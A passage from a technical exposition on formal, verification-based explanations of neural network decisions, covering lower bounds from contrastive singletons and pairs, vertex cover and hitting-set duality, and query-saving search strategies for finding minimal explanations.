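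By contrast, the explanation itself can be larger than necessary in the three-input network of Bassan and Katz, where $\{3\}$ is the minimum explanation and $\{1, 2\}$ is another minimal one. Feature 3 alone covers both contrastive pairs, $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$, so the lower bound is 1, which is exact. A search that ends with $\{1, 2\}$ gets a ratio of 2 because its explanation is twice as large as the minimum.

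### A cover that is too large to be a bound

The formula uses the size of a minimum vertex cover, which is NP-hard to compute. Bassan and Katz note that exact solvers often finish quickly on graphs of pairs, and that a fast greedy algorithm can be used when there are many features. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 306,936 possible pairs of pixels, so the graph can be large.

The standard greedy algorithm picks any edge that the cover does not yet touch, adds both of its endpoints to the cover, and repeats until the cover touches every edge. The edges it picks have no endpoints in common, because after each pick the cover touches every edge at those two points. Suppose it picks $k$ edges. Its cover has $2k$ points. Any cover needs at least one point from each of the $k$ edges, and these points are all different, so the minimum is at least $k$:

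$$k \le \tau(P) \le 2k.$$

The algorithm's cover is therefore at most twice the minimum size, which is the guarantee that *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) cites for greedy vertex cover. But a lower bound on explanation size must never exceed the size of the smallest explanation, and the greedy cover can be larger than the minimum cover.

The example shows the error. The algorithm may pick the edge $b$–$c$ and add both features to the cover. This cover also touches $b$–$d$, so the algorithm stops with $\{b, c\}$. Using the size of this cover would give a bound of $1 + 2 = 3$ and "prove" that every explanation has at least three features, although $\{a, b\}$ has two. The explanation $\{a, c, d\}$ would get a ratio of $3/3 = 1$ and pass for a minimum explanation. (For $\{a, b\}$ the ratio would be $2/3$, an impossible value that would at least expose the mistake.)

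The number of edges the algorithm picked is a valid bound. Here it picked one, so the lower bound is $1 + 1 = 2$, which is correct. The correction only requires halving the size of the cover.

Bassan and Katz write that in their experiments they calculated the minimum vertex cover "using the classic 2-approximating greedy algorithm". They do not state whether they used the size of the cover or the number of disjoint edges as the lower bound. The ratios they report are proved if they used the number of edges, but if they used the size of the cover, some of the lower bounds may be too high and the ratios too low.

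Even with this possible error, the correct ratio would be at most twice the reported one. With $|S|$ singletons and $k$ picked edges, the doubtful bound would be $|S| + 2k$ and the valid one $|S| + k$, which is at least half as large. The two ratios would be much closer if most of the bound came from singletons. With 40 singletons and 5 picked edges, for example, the bounds would be 50 and 45.

### Better bounds from matchings and linear programming

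A *matching* is a set of edges with no endpoints in common. Every matching gives a valid bound, and a larger one gives a better bound. The greedy algorithm may stop with a matching smaller than the largest possible. If the pairs form a path $w$–$x$–$y$–$z$ and the algorithm picks the middle edge, it stops after one edge, but the two outer edges form a matching of size two. Efficient algorithms can find the largest matching in any graph.

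This bound is exact when the features divide into two groups and every pair has one feature in each group. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that the largest matching in such a graph has as many edges as the minimum vertex cover has points. The features in the example divide this way, with $b$ in one group and $c$ and $d$ in the other. The bound is too low for a triangle, whose largest matching has one edge, because any two edges share a point, but whose minimum vertex cover has two points.

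Linear programming can close some of this gap. A *linear program* minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve it efficiently. Give each feature $i$ a number $z_i \ge 0$ and solve

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i + z_j \ge 1 \;\text{ for every pair } \{i, j\} \in P.$$

If each $z_i$ had to be 0 or 1, the features with $z_i = 1$ would form a vertex cover, and the program would find a minimum one. Allowing fractions adds candidates, so the lowest sum can only go down or stay the same. That sum is therefore a lower bound on $\tau(P)$, and it can be rounded up because $\tau(P)$ is a whole number.

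The resulting bound is at least as good as the bound from any matching. The numbers on the two endpoints of each edge in a matching must add up to at least 1, and no two of these edges share an endpoint, so if the matching has $k$ edges, the sum is at least $k$.

In the triangle, giving each feature $1/2$ satisfies all three inequalities, with a sum of 1.5. No lower sum is possible, because adding the inequalities gives $2(z_1 + z_2 + z_3) \ge 3$. Rounding up gives 2, which is exact.

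Rounding error can make a numerical solver's result slightly too high, and rounding that result up to the next integer could produce a false bound. A safe check assigns each pair a nonnegative weight so that the weights of the pairs containing any one feature add up to at most 1. The total weight is then always a valid lower bound. For the triangle, a weight of $1/2$ on each pair gives 1.5 again, and checking it takes only addition. A matching is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

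The following table compares the methods. The last row uses a vote that passes when at least four of five features are 1. In this example all five are 1, so changing any two flips the class, and all ten possible pairs are contrastive.

| Contrastive pairs | Edges picked by the greedy algorithm | Linear program, rounded up | Minimum vertex cover | Size of the greedy cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
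| $b$–$c$, $b$–$d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| path $w$–$x$–$y$–$z$, middle edge first | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| triangle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all ten pairs among five features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The size of the greedy cover happens to be right in three of the four rows, but it can't be used as a bound because the algorithm's output doesn't distinguish those rows from the first, where the size is wrong.

The linear program's lower bound can be smaller than the minimum vertex cover by a factor of almost 2. When all pairs among $n$ features are contrastive, giving every feature a value of $1/2$ yields a sum of $n/2$, but the minimum vertex cover has $n - 1$ features. The bound is always at least half the size of the minimum cover. At least one feature in every pair has a value of $1/2$ or more, so the features with such values form a cover, and their count is at most twice the sum.

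### Why no fast method guarantees more than half

Complexity theorists use gap problems to study how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the minimum vertex cover. In a gap problem, an algorithm must decide whether a graph has a cover of at most $k$ points or every cover has at least $k'$, given that one of the two holds. If this is NP-hard for $k' = \rho k$, then no fast algorithm can guarantee a cover smaller than $\rho$ times the minimum, unless P = NP.

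The same hardness applies to lower bounds. Suppose a fast method always returned a valid lower bound greater than $\tau(P)/\rho$. It would return at most $k$ on a graph with a cover of at most $k$ points, and more than $k$ on a graph that needs at least $\rho k$ points, so it would solve the gap problem.

Dinur and Safra proved that approximation within a factor of 1.3606 is NP-hard, which was the best result of this kind for a long time. Later work extended this to every factor below $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414, which *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) lists as the best known result. Khot and Regev had already shown that approximation within any factor below 2 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true (Bazzi, Fiorini and colleagues, 2015, *No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover within a Factor 2-ε*).

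Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all constraints can hold together from systems in which almost none can. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that one of its models had found. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented* that the formalization covers the full statement.

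Together with Khot and Regev's result, this implies that approximating vertex cover within any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard. The greedy count and the linear program always reach at least half of $\tau(P)$, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fixed fraction unless P = NP.

Bazzi and colleagues proved, without assuming that P and NP differ, a limit on improving the linear program above by adding inequalities that every vertex cover satisfies. Any such program that guarantees a factor below 2 needs a number of inequalities that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

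Neural networks can produce the hard graphs too. For any graph, we can build a network with one binary feature $x_i$ for each point and one neuron that computes $\max(0, 1 - x_i - x_j)$ for each edge. The network outputs class 1 when all these neurons output 0. If every feature is 1, setting one feature to 0 activates no neuron, but setting the features at both ends of an edge to 0 activates the neuron for that edge. The contrastive pairs are therefore exactly the edges of the graph.

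These are worst cases, and a trained network may produce much easier graphs. Bassan and Katz's experience suggests that an exact solver is still worth trying. Mixed-integer solvers also maintain a valid lower bound while running, so even a run that hits its time limit can give a better bound than the linear program.

For contrastive sets of more than two features, the simple guarantee weakens from a factor of 2 to a factor of $k$, the size of the largest set. For $k \ge 4$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. The proof came from work with the AI model ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. Karthik C.S. and Minzer (2026) rewrote and communicated it in *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover*.

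## Hitting sets: how all contrastive sets together determine the minimum explanation

The bound from singletons and pairs is exact for the example network's approval, but it is 0 for the vote in which 10 of 20 features must be 1. That vote has only larger contrastive sets, since changing any 11 features can flip it. Contrastive sets of all sizes together determine the minimum explanation exactly, because it is the smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with every contrastive set.

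A *hitting set* of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. A vertex cover is a hitting set of a collection of pairs. As with explanations, a hitting set is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set, and minimum if no hitting set has fewer elements. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, illustrate the difference with the sets $\{1, 4\}$ and $\{2, 3, 4\}$. The hitting set $\{1, 2\}$ is minimal, because 1 hits only the first set and 2 hits only the second, but it is not minimum, because $\{4\}$ hits both.

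### The proof in both directions

Every explanation hits every contrastive set. To prove the converse, suppose that $E$ is not an explanation. By the complement relation, the features outside $E$ then form a contrastive set, and $E$ shares no feature with it. So a set that is not an explanation always misses some contrastive set, and

$$E \text{ is an explanation} \iff E \cap C \neq \emptyset \;\text{ for every contrastive set } C.$$

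Every contrastive set contains a minimal one, and any set that hits the minimal one also hits the larger one. An explanation therefore only needs to hit the minimal contrastive sets, and the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets.

The same argument works with the roles exchanged. A contrastive set hits every explanation. Conversely, if $C$ is not contrastive, the features outside $C$ form an explanation that $C$ does not hit. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal explanations. This *duality* between explanations and contrastive sets holds for any classifier.

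In the example, the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$ are the two minimal explanations, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the two explanations are the three contrastive sets. The feature $a$ hits both explanations by itself, and a hitting set without $a$ must contain $b$ to hit the first and either $c$ or $d$ to hit the second.

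Marques-Silva concludes that a feature is relevant, meaning that it belongs to some minimal explanation, exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. Suppose a feature $i$ is in a minimal hitting set $H$. At least one set in the collection must contain $i$ and no other element of $H$, because otherwise $H$ would still hit every set without $i$. So a feature in a minimal explanation is also in a minimal contrastive set, and exchanging the roles of explanations and contrastive sets proves the converse. The earlier result that both members of a contrastive pair are relevant is the two-feature case. In the 20-feature vote, which has no pairs, a minimal contrastive set of 11 features proves that all 11 are relevant.

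The number of features in the minimum explanation now has a formula. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the collection of all minimal contrastive sets, and let $\tau$ stand for the size of a minimum hitting set of any collection, as it did for graphs of pairs. If $\mathcal{G}$ is any collection of contrastive sets and $E_{\min}$ is a minimum explanation, then

$$\tau(\mathcal{G}) \;\le\; \tau(\mathcal{C}) = |E_{\min}|.$$

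The inequality holds because $E_{\min}$ hits every contrastive set, including those in $\mathcal{G}$. The bound from singletons and pairs uses a $\mathcal{G}$ that contains only contrastive sets of one or two features. An incomplete collection gives a valid bound, but its minimum hitting set may not be an explanation.

Duality also gives bounds on how many features must change to flip a decision. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020), the published version of their duality paper, connects this number to robustness, since a decision is harder to disturb if only large contrastive sets can flip it. When the example network rejects the input with every feature at 0, the rejection has two explanations, $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, which share no features. Every contrastive set must include a feature from each, so flipping the rejection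 takes at least two changes.

### From faulty circuits to classifiers

The duality is older than explainable AI. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, studied how to find the faulty components of a system from a logical description of how its components behave when they work. Suppose someone observes behaviour that could not occur if every component worked. A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components such that the observation is possible if those components are faulty and all the others work. Each conflict set contains at least one faulty component, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

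Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three bits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, a working adder outputs a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1, because the total is 2, or 10 in binary. The faulty adder outputs 1 and 0 instead. The three diagnoses are $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_2, A_2\}$ and $\{X_2, O_1\}$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are "exclusive or" gates, $A_2$ is an "and" gate and $O_1$ is an "or" gate.

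$X_1$ and $X_2$ form one minimal conflict set, because the sum bit would be 0 if both worked. $X_1$, $A_2$ and $O_1$ form another, because the carry bit would be 1 if all three worked. These are the same lists as in the example network, with $X_1$ as $a$, $X_2$ as $b$, and $A_2$ and $O_1$ as $c$ and $d$. The fifth gate, $A_1$, corresponds to $e$ and appears in no diagnosis.

Marques-Silva treats an explanation as a diagnosis by regarding each feature as a component that "works" when it has its actual value. The observation is that the network outputs a class other than $c$. This contradicts the assumption that all components work, because the network outputs $c$ when every feature has its actual value. A minimal conflict set is a minimal set of features that cannot all keep their actual values if the class changes, so it is a minimal explanation. A diagnosis is a minimal contrastive set.

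Researchers in constraint solving found the same relationship in lists of constraints that no assignment of values can satisfy together. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a group of these constraints that cannot be satisfied together, but can be if any one of them is removed. A *minimal correction subset* is a minimal group whose removal makes the remaining constraints satisfiable. Liffiton and Sakallah credit three research groups with independently noticing that the subsets of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind.

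One application is finding type errors in computer programs, where each minimal unsatisfiable subset is a separate explanation of the error. Repairing one subset may not fix the program, since others can remain. Liffiton and Sakallah's algorithm first finds all the correction subsets, because satisfiable sets of constraints are easier to find than unsatisfiable ones, and then computes the minimal unsatisfiable subsets as their hitting sets.

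Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) brought the result to machine learning in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They write a decision as a set of constraints, with one permanent constraint that the class is not $c$ and one removable constraint $x_i = v_i$ for each feature. For the approval in the example, the permanent constraint is $4a + 2b + c + d \le 5.5$, and the removable ones are $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 1$, $d = 1$ and $e = 1$. No input satisfies all six. The constraints $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ alone contradict the permanent one, and removing $a = 1$ from the full list resolves the contradiction. Minimal explanations are therefore minimal unsatisfiable subsets, minimal contrastive sets are minimal correction subsets, and the duality follows from Reiter's theorem.

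The duality has a one-line proof. Ignatiev and colleagues used it to build what they describe as the first algorithm that lists every minimal explanation of a decision. They tested the algorithm on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, using six datasets. On data about German credit applicants, a decision had an average of 59.2 minimal explanations and 66.8 minimal contrastive sets, and listing them took an average of 748 solver calls. On data about loans from Lending Club, a decision had an average of only 1.8 minimal explanations and 2.0 minimal contrastive sets.

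With more than two classes, the duality holds only if the contrastive sets include every set that can change the prediction to *any* other class. Suppose a bank's network can approve an application, reject it or refer it to an employee. Fixing a set of features that hits every set able to turn an approval into a rejection rules out rejection, but the network might still refer the application. The sets for rejection alone do give a lower bound on the size of an explanation, because each of them is contrastive.

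### Finding the minimum without the full collection

Listing every contrastive set before looking for a minimum hitting set can be wasteful, because a few of them may be enough. In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues used the *implicit hitting set* approach, which finds contrastive sets only as it needs them. The collection starts empty, and each round has these steps:

1. Compute a minimum hitting set $h$ of the contrastive sets found so far. In the first round, $h$ is the empty set.
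2. Fix the features in $h$, free all the others, and run a verification query.
3. If the result is UNSAT, $h$ is a minimum explanation, and the search ends.
4. If the result is SAT, add the set of features that the witness changed to the collection, and start the next round.

The size of $h$ is a lower bound on the size of every explanation in every round. The collection contains only contrastive sets, so every explanation hits all of them and has at least as many features as $h$. Adding sets to the collection cannot make its minimum hitting set smaller, so the bound never goes down. When the query returns UNSAT, $h$ is itself an explanation, and the bound implies that no explanation is smaller.

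The search always ends. The witness changes only freed features, so the new contrastive set shares no features with $h$. This means $h$ can never be a hitting set again, and there are only finitely many sets of features to try.

One run on the example's approval takes a minimal contrastive set from each witness. The approval is guaranteed only if the lowest possible sum exceeds 5.5.

| Round | Contrastive sets found so far | Minimum hitting set | Lower bound | Lowest possible sum | New contrastive set |
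| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | $\emptyset$ | 0 | 0 | $\{a\}$ |
| 2 | $\{a\}$ | $\{a\}$ | 1 | 4 | $\{b, c\}$ |
| 3 | $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ | $\{a, c\}$ | 2 | 5 | $\{b, d\}$ |
| 4 | $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$, $\{b, d\}$ | $\{a, b\}$ | 2 | 6 | none (UNSAT) |

In round 3, $\{a, b\}$ is also a minimum hitting set. If the program had picked it instead of $\{a, c\}$, the search would have ended one round earlier without finding $\{b, d\}$. The search can therefore find an exact minimum explanation without finding every contrastive set.

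The hitting set in the first step has to be minimum. If the program accepted any minimal hitting set, it could pick $\{a, c, d\}$ in round 4, get UNSAT and wrongly report three features as the minimum.

Small contrastive sets speed up the search because large ones are easy to hit, but a solver's witness may change many features unnecessarily. If the solver always sets every freed feature to 0, the new contrastive set contains every feature outside $h$, so the next hitting set needs only one feature that $h$ lacked. In the worst case, the search then tries the empty set, all five single features and all ten pairs before it finishes, which takes 16 queries.

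A program can reduce a witness's set to a minimal contrastive set by fixing the set's features one at a time at their actual values. After fixing each feature, it runs a query to test whether changing the remaining features in the set can still flip the decision. If so, the program removes the fixed feature from the set permanently. Otherwise, it frees the feature again and keeps it in the set. By monotonicity, one pass through the features is enough.

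In the example, this saves nothing, because the reductions in the table's run can take 12 queries on top of the 4 in the main search. But if the network had 95 more features like $e$, which never affect the decision, the search could take 5,051 queries without reductions and about 300 with them.

The search can also start with a collection of singletons and pairs instead of an empty one. The size of its first hitting set then equals the lower bound from singletons and pairs, and later rounds can raise that bound but never lower it. In the example, the first hitting set is $\{a, b\}$, and one query proves that it is a minimum explanation. If a search stops early, its latest lower bound can still be used in the approximation ratio.

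### Contrastive sets of three or more features

Contrastive sets of three features can give a tighter lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation than singletons and pairs alone. For example, if a vote passes when at least three of five features are 1, and all five are 1, then changing any three features can flip the result but changing two cannot. There are therefore no contrastive singletons or pairs, and the bound from them is 0. A set that hits all ten triples can leave out at most two features, so the triples give a bound of 3, which is the exact size of the minimum explanation.

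Let $\mathcal{C}_k$ be the collection of minimal contrastive sets with $k$ features. The general formula in the appendix of Bassan and Katz, which can give too high a bound, equates the size of the minimum explanation with

$$\tau(\mathcal{C}_1) + \tau(\mathcal{C}_2) + \tau(\mathcal{C}_3) + \cdots,$$

where the sum runs up to the largest size needed.

A classifier with four binary features shows how the sum can count one feature twice. It outputs 1 when

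$$a \vee (b \wedge (c \vee d))$$

is true, and all four features are 1. To change the output to 0, $a$ must become 0, and so must either $b$ or both $c$ and $d$. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$. One feature is enough to hit the only pair, and one is enough to hit the only triple, so the sum is 2. But $\{a\}$ is an explanation, because the output is 1 whenever $a$ is 1. (The example network's rejection of the all-zero input has the same two minimal contrastive sets, so the formula fails there too.)

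The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, we can replace the part after $a$ with a condition on separate groups of features, of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, that holds when every group contains at least one 1. When all features are 1, each minimal contrastive set consists of $a$ and one whole group. With ten groups, the sum is 10, but $\{a\}$ is still an explanation.

When the sum includes every size, it is actually an upper bound on the minimum. Combining the minimum hitting sets for the separate sizes gives a set that hits every contrastive set and is therefore an explanation. The correct lower bound uses a single hitting set for all the sets with at least two features:

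$$|E| \;\ge\; |S| + \tau(\mathcal{C}_2 \cup \mathcal{C}_3 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{C}_k).$$

As with pairs, $|S|$ can stay a separate term because no larger minimal contrastive set contains a singleton. When the bound includes minimal contrastive sets of every size, it equals the size of the minimum explanation. Bassan and Katz's experiments used only singletons and pairs, so the mistake does not affect their bounds.

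Searching for larger sets soon becomes slow. Bassan and Katz note that finding all contrastive sets of size $k$ among $m$ features can take $\binom{m}{k}$ queries, one for each candidate set, and that each query may also take longer because more features are free to vary. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 80,007,984 triples of pixels, about 261 times the number of pairs.

### A bound from sets that do not overlap

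Some lower bounds on the size of an explanation can be found without computing a hitting set. If no two of $p$ contrastive sets share a feature, every explanation must include a different feature from each set, so it has at least $p$ features. The sets can be of any size, and a matching in the graph of pairs is the special case in which each set has two features.

A simple algorithm can collect such sets. It first frees every feature and reduces the witness to a minimal contrastive set. It then fixes the features in that set and frees the rest. If the result is SAT, the new witness gives a contrastive set that does not overlap with the first, and the bound goes up by one. The algorithm fixes the new set's features as well and continues until a query returns UNSAT.

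The UNSAT result also shows that all the fixed features together form an explanation. If the search found $p$ sets with at most $k$ features each, this explanation has at most $pk$ features. Every explanation has at least $p$, so this explanation is at most $k$ times as large as the minimum.

In the example, the search might find $\{a\}$ and then $\{b, c\}$. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ fixed, the sum is at least 7, so the next query returns UNSAT. The lower bound is 2 and the explanation is $\{a, b, c\}$, but $c$ can still be removed.

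This bound can be very weak when the sets overlap. Any two sets of 11 features among 20 overlap, so the bound for the 20-feature vote is only 1, although its minimum explanation has 10 features. Extending the linear program for pairs to larger sets raises the bound only to 2, because giving each feature the value $1/11$ satisfies the inequality for every set of 11, and the total is $20/11$, which rounds up to 2.

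### The cost of an exact answer

A decision can have exponentially many minimal contrastive sets, and sometimes the search must find all of them before it can finish. The 20-feature vote has 167,960, one for each choice of 11 features. Suppose a search has found all but one. The nine features outside the missing set hit every set found so far, but they are too few to guarantee the result. The minimum hitting set therefore has at most nine features, and the lower bound reaches 10 only when the search finds the last set.

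Hitting sets are also hard to compute. Liffiton and Sakallah note that deciding whether a collection has a hitting set of at most $k$ elements is NP-complete. Finding a *minimal* hitting set is much easier, because a program can start with all the elements and remove each one in turn if the rest still hit every set.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard such questions are for different models with binary features:

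| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this set an explanation? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does an explanation with at most $k$ features exist? | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features flip the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |

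For a single neuron, sorting replaces the search for hitting sets. Fixing a feature raises the lowest possible sum by a set amount, whatever the other features do. We can therefore find a minimum explanation by fixing the features with the largest amounts first, until the decision is certain. In the example, $a$ adds 4 and $b$ adds 2, which raises the lowest sum to 6 and makes the decision certain. A single neuron can also compute the 20-feature vote, where fixing any ten features gives a minimum explanation. The 167,960 rounds are thus due to the hitting-set method and do not mean that the decision is hard to explain.

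This shortcut fails in networks with hidden layers because the effect of fixing one feature can depend on the others. For these networks, the second question in the table has the same two-level structure as relevance, while the third needs only a changed input as its certificate. The smallest explanation is harder to find than the smallest contrastive set, even though duality treats explanations and contrastive sets symmetrically. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that later studies found similar hardness for ensembles of trees.

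The implicit hitting set search breaks a $\Sigma_2^P$ problem into queries and hitting-set problems that are each at the level of NP. If a polynomial number of these were always enough, every problem in $\Sigma_2^P$ would be solvable in polynomial time with an NP solver, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Finding a minimal explanation, by contrast, takes at most one query per feature.

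Minimum explanations took much longer to compute than minimal ones in the 2018 experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues, which used small networks with one hidden layer. On hepatitis data with 19 features, minimum explanations averaged 9.39 features and minimal ones 11.42. With the faster of the two types of solver, a minimum explanation took 2.89 seconds on average and a minimal one 0.06 seconds. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits using 784 pixels, a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average, while the search for a minimum explanation did not finish within an hour for any image.

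## Finding singletons and pairs, and using them to shorten the search for an explanation

Finding a minimum explanation can take too long, even for small networks. Bassan and Katz therefore settle for a minimal explanation and look for contrastive singletons and pairs at the same time. The singletons and pairs provide the lower bound and also shorten the search by showing in advance that certain features must stay in the explanation.

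### Two searches in parallel

The algorithm runs two processes that share their results as they go.

The *lower-bounding process* looks for small contrastive sets. It first runs one query per feature, which finds every singleton. Then it sets the singletons aside and runs one query for each pair of remaining features. A 28-by-28-pixel image takes 784 queries for the single pixels and up to 306,936 more for the pairs. If 100 pixels are singletons, 233,586 pairs remain.

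The *upper-bounding process* looks for an explanation by starting with every feature fixed and trying to free them one at a time. If the result is UNSAT, the feature stays free while the process tries the rest. If the result is SAT, the process fixes the feature again and does not retry it.

After one query per feature, the features that are still fixed form a minimal explanation. Each stayed fixed because freeing it allowed the decision to flip, and by monotonicity, freeing more features later can only make flipping easier. The fixed features are also an explanation at every earlier stage, so a search that runs out of time still leaves a valid explanation, though perhaps a large one.

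The order in which features are tried determines whether the search in the example network ends with $\{a, c, d\}$ or with the smaller $\{a, b\}$. Bassan and Katz rank the features with LIME, a heuristic that estimates importance by fitting a simple linear model around the input, and try the least important ones first. A poor ranking can make the explanation larger but not false. *FAME* points out that this is circular, since a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

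### Why later queries take longer

A query with one free feature is easy for the solver to answer. The networks in Bassan and Katz's experiments have two hidden layers, with 30 and 10 ReLU neurons. If only one pixel varies, the weighted sum of each first-layer neuron is a linear function of that pixel and crosses zero at most once, so the 30 neurons divide the pixel's range into at most 31 intervals. Within each interval, the second-layer sums are also linear, so the ten neurons divide it into at most 11 pieces. The class scores are therefore linear on each of at most $31 \times 11 = 341$ pieces, and checking the ends of the pieces answers the query.

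If all 784 pixels vary, each of the 40 neurons may be on or off, which allows up to $2^{40}$ combinations, or about a trillion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) describes the usual way to avoid trying them all, called *branch and bound*. The solver computes a lower bound on the margin by which the actual class beats every other class. If the bound is positive, no flip exists. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU neuron whose sign is still undetermined and computes separate bounds for the cases where it is on and off. When few features are free, most neurons have a determined sign from the start, but each of the others can double the number of cases.

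The upper-bounding process frees more features as it runs, so its last queries tend to be the slowest. Those queries also concern the features that LIME ranked highest, many of which have to stay in the explanation.

### What singletons and pairs save

The upper-bounding process can skip testing singletons, because every explanation contains them. Once it has freed one member of a contrastive pair, it can also skip testing the other, because freeing both would allow the network's prediction to change.

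In the example, suppose the process tries $b$, $c$, $d$, $e$ and $a$ in that order and has already found the singleton $\{a\}$ and the pairs $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$. The approval requires a sum above 5.5.

| Feature to free | Already free | Lowest possible sum | Outcome | Query needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $b$ | none | 6 | stays free | yes |
| $c$ | $b$ | 5 | must stay fixed | no, pair with $b$ |
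| $d$ | $b$ | 5 | must stay fixed | no, pair with $b$ |
| $e$ | $b$ | 6 | stays free | yes |
| $a$ | $b$, $e$ | 2 | must stay fixed | no, singleton |

The process runs two queries instead of five and ends with the same explanation, $\{a, c, d\}$, because it skips only queries with predictable results. The lower-bounding process used 11 queries to find the singleton and the pairs, so the total is higher. The method saves time in larger networks, where a quick query with one or two free features can replace a slow one with hundreds.

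The two processes run side by side, so a pair may be found only after the upper-bounding process has tested both of its features. Finding it then doesn't save any tests, but the pair still counts towards the lower bound. Larger contrastive sets could help in the same way as pairs, because once all but one of a set's features are free, the last one has to stay in the explanation.

### Freeing many features with one query

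Singletons and pairs save queries that would have returned SAT. To save UNSAT queries, Bassan and Katz free whole blocks of features at once. With a perfect ranking, all the features that can be freed would come before those that must stay fixed, so a binary search could find the boundary. The search starts by freeing the first half of the list. If the result is UNSAT, that half stays free and the search moves to the second half. If it is SAT, the search tries a smaller block from the start of the list.

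The binary search is sound even when the ranking is bad. By monotonicity, if freeing the first ten features allows a flip, so does freeing the first eleven. Therefore, a longest block of features can be freed without allowing a flip, and the feature right after it must stay fixed. A new binary search then starts on the rest of the list.

Suppose 50 of 784 pixels must stay and the ranking puts them all at the end. Ten queries free the other 734 pixels and show that the next one has to stay. These queries don't show that the remaining 49 must also stay, so the process runs a new binary search for each, which takes 193 more queries. The total is 203 queries, compared with 784 for testing one pixel at a time.

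Most of those 203 queries are attempts to find blocks of removable features where none exist. De Palma and Urban found that once a block has shrunk to one feature and the query still fails, further removable blocks are rare. Their algorithm, FaVeX, therefore switches to single features after the first such failure, which would cut the total in this example to about 60. It also gives each block query a tenth of the time it allows for a single-feature query. To rank the features, FaVeX frees each one alone and computes a lower bound on the winning margin. Features with larger bounds come first.

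Queries for single features cannot replace a query for the block. *FAME* explains that a program can test many features in parallel and keep all those that must stay, but it can't free all the features that passed the test individually, since two of them may form a contrastive pair.

*FAME* avoids the ranking altogether by bounding the joint effect of a block. For each other class $k$, it computes a linear function of the input that is never smaller than the score of $k$ minus the score of the actual class. Let $\beta_k$ be the value of this function at the actual input, and let $g_{k,j}$ be the most that changing feature $j$ can add to it. A block $A$ can go free if

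$$\beta_k + \sum_{j \in A} g_{k,j} < 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

Finding the largest such block is a knapsack problem, in which each feature takes up some of a limited budget. The example network has a budget of 2.5, since the sum is 8 and approval requires more than 5.5. Features $a$ to $e$ take up 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0, respectively. The largest block that fits is $\{c, d, e\}$, which leaves the minimum explanation $\{a, b\}$. The bound is exact here because the sum is linear. In a deep network the bound is looser, so the method may keep features in the explanation that could be left free.

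### Features that must stay because others are already free

A feature that is not a singleton can become indispensable during the search. This follows from a result by Huang and colleagues in the discussion of relevance. If $E$ is an explanation and $E \setminus \{t\}$ is not, then every minimal explanation inside $E$ contains $t$. The upper-bounding process searches only within its current explanation, so it can keep $t$ permanently, even if other explanations omit it.

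Showing that $E \setminus \{t\}$ is not an explanation normally takes a query in which $t$ and all the freed features vary. Bassan and Katz instead let only $t$ vary and fix the freed features at values that helped flip the decision before. They expect inputs that flip the decision to lie close together, so these values may help flip it again. They call the features they find this way *local singletons*.

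Let $R$ be the set of features that the process has freed. Suppose it tries to free another feature and gets SAT, with an input $w$ that flips the decision. To test a further feature $t$, the solver looks for a flip among the inputs $x$ with

$$x_j = \begin{cases} w_j & \text{if } j \in R, \\ v_j & \text{if } j \notin R \text{ and } j \neq t, \end{cases}$$

while $x_t$ takes any allowed value. A flip shows that $t$ must stay, because the input agrees with $v$ on every feature of $E$ except $t$. If there is no flip, $t$ remains undecided. Other values of the freed features might still work, for example if a freed pixel has to be dark to cause a flip with one pixel and bright to cause one with another.

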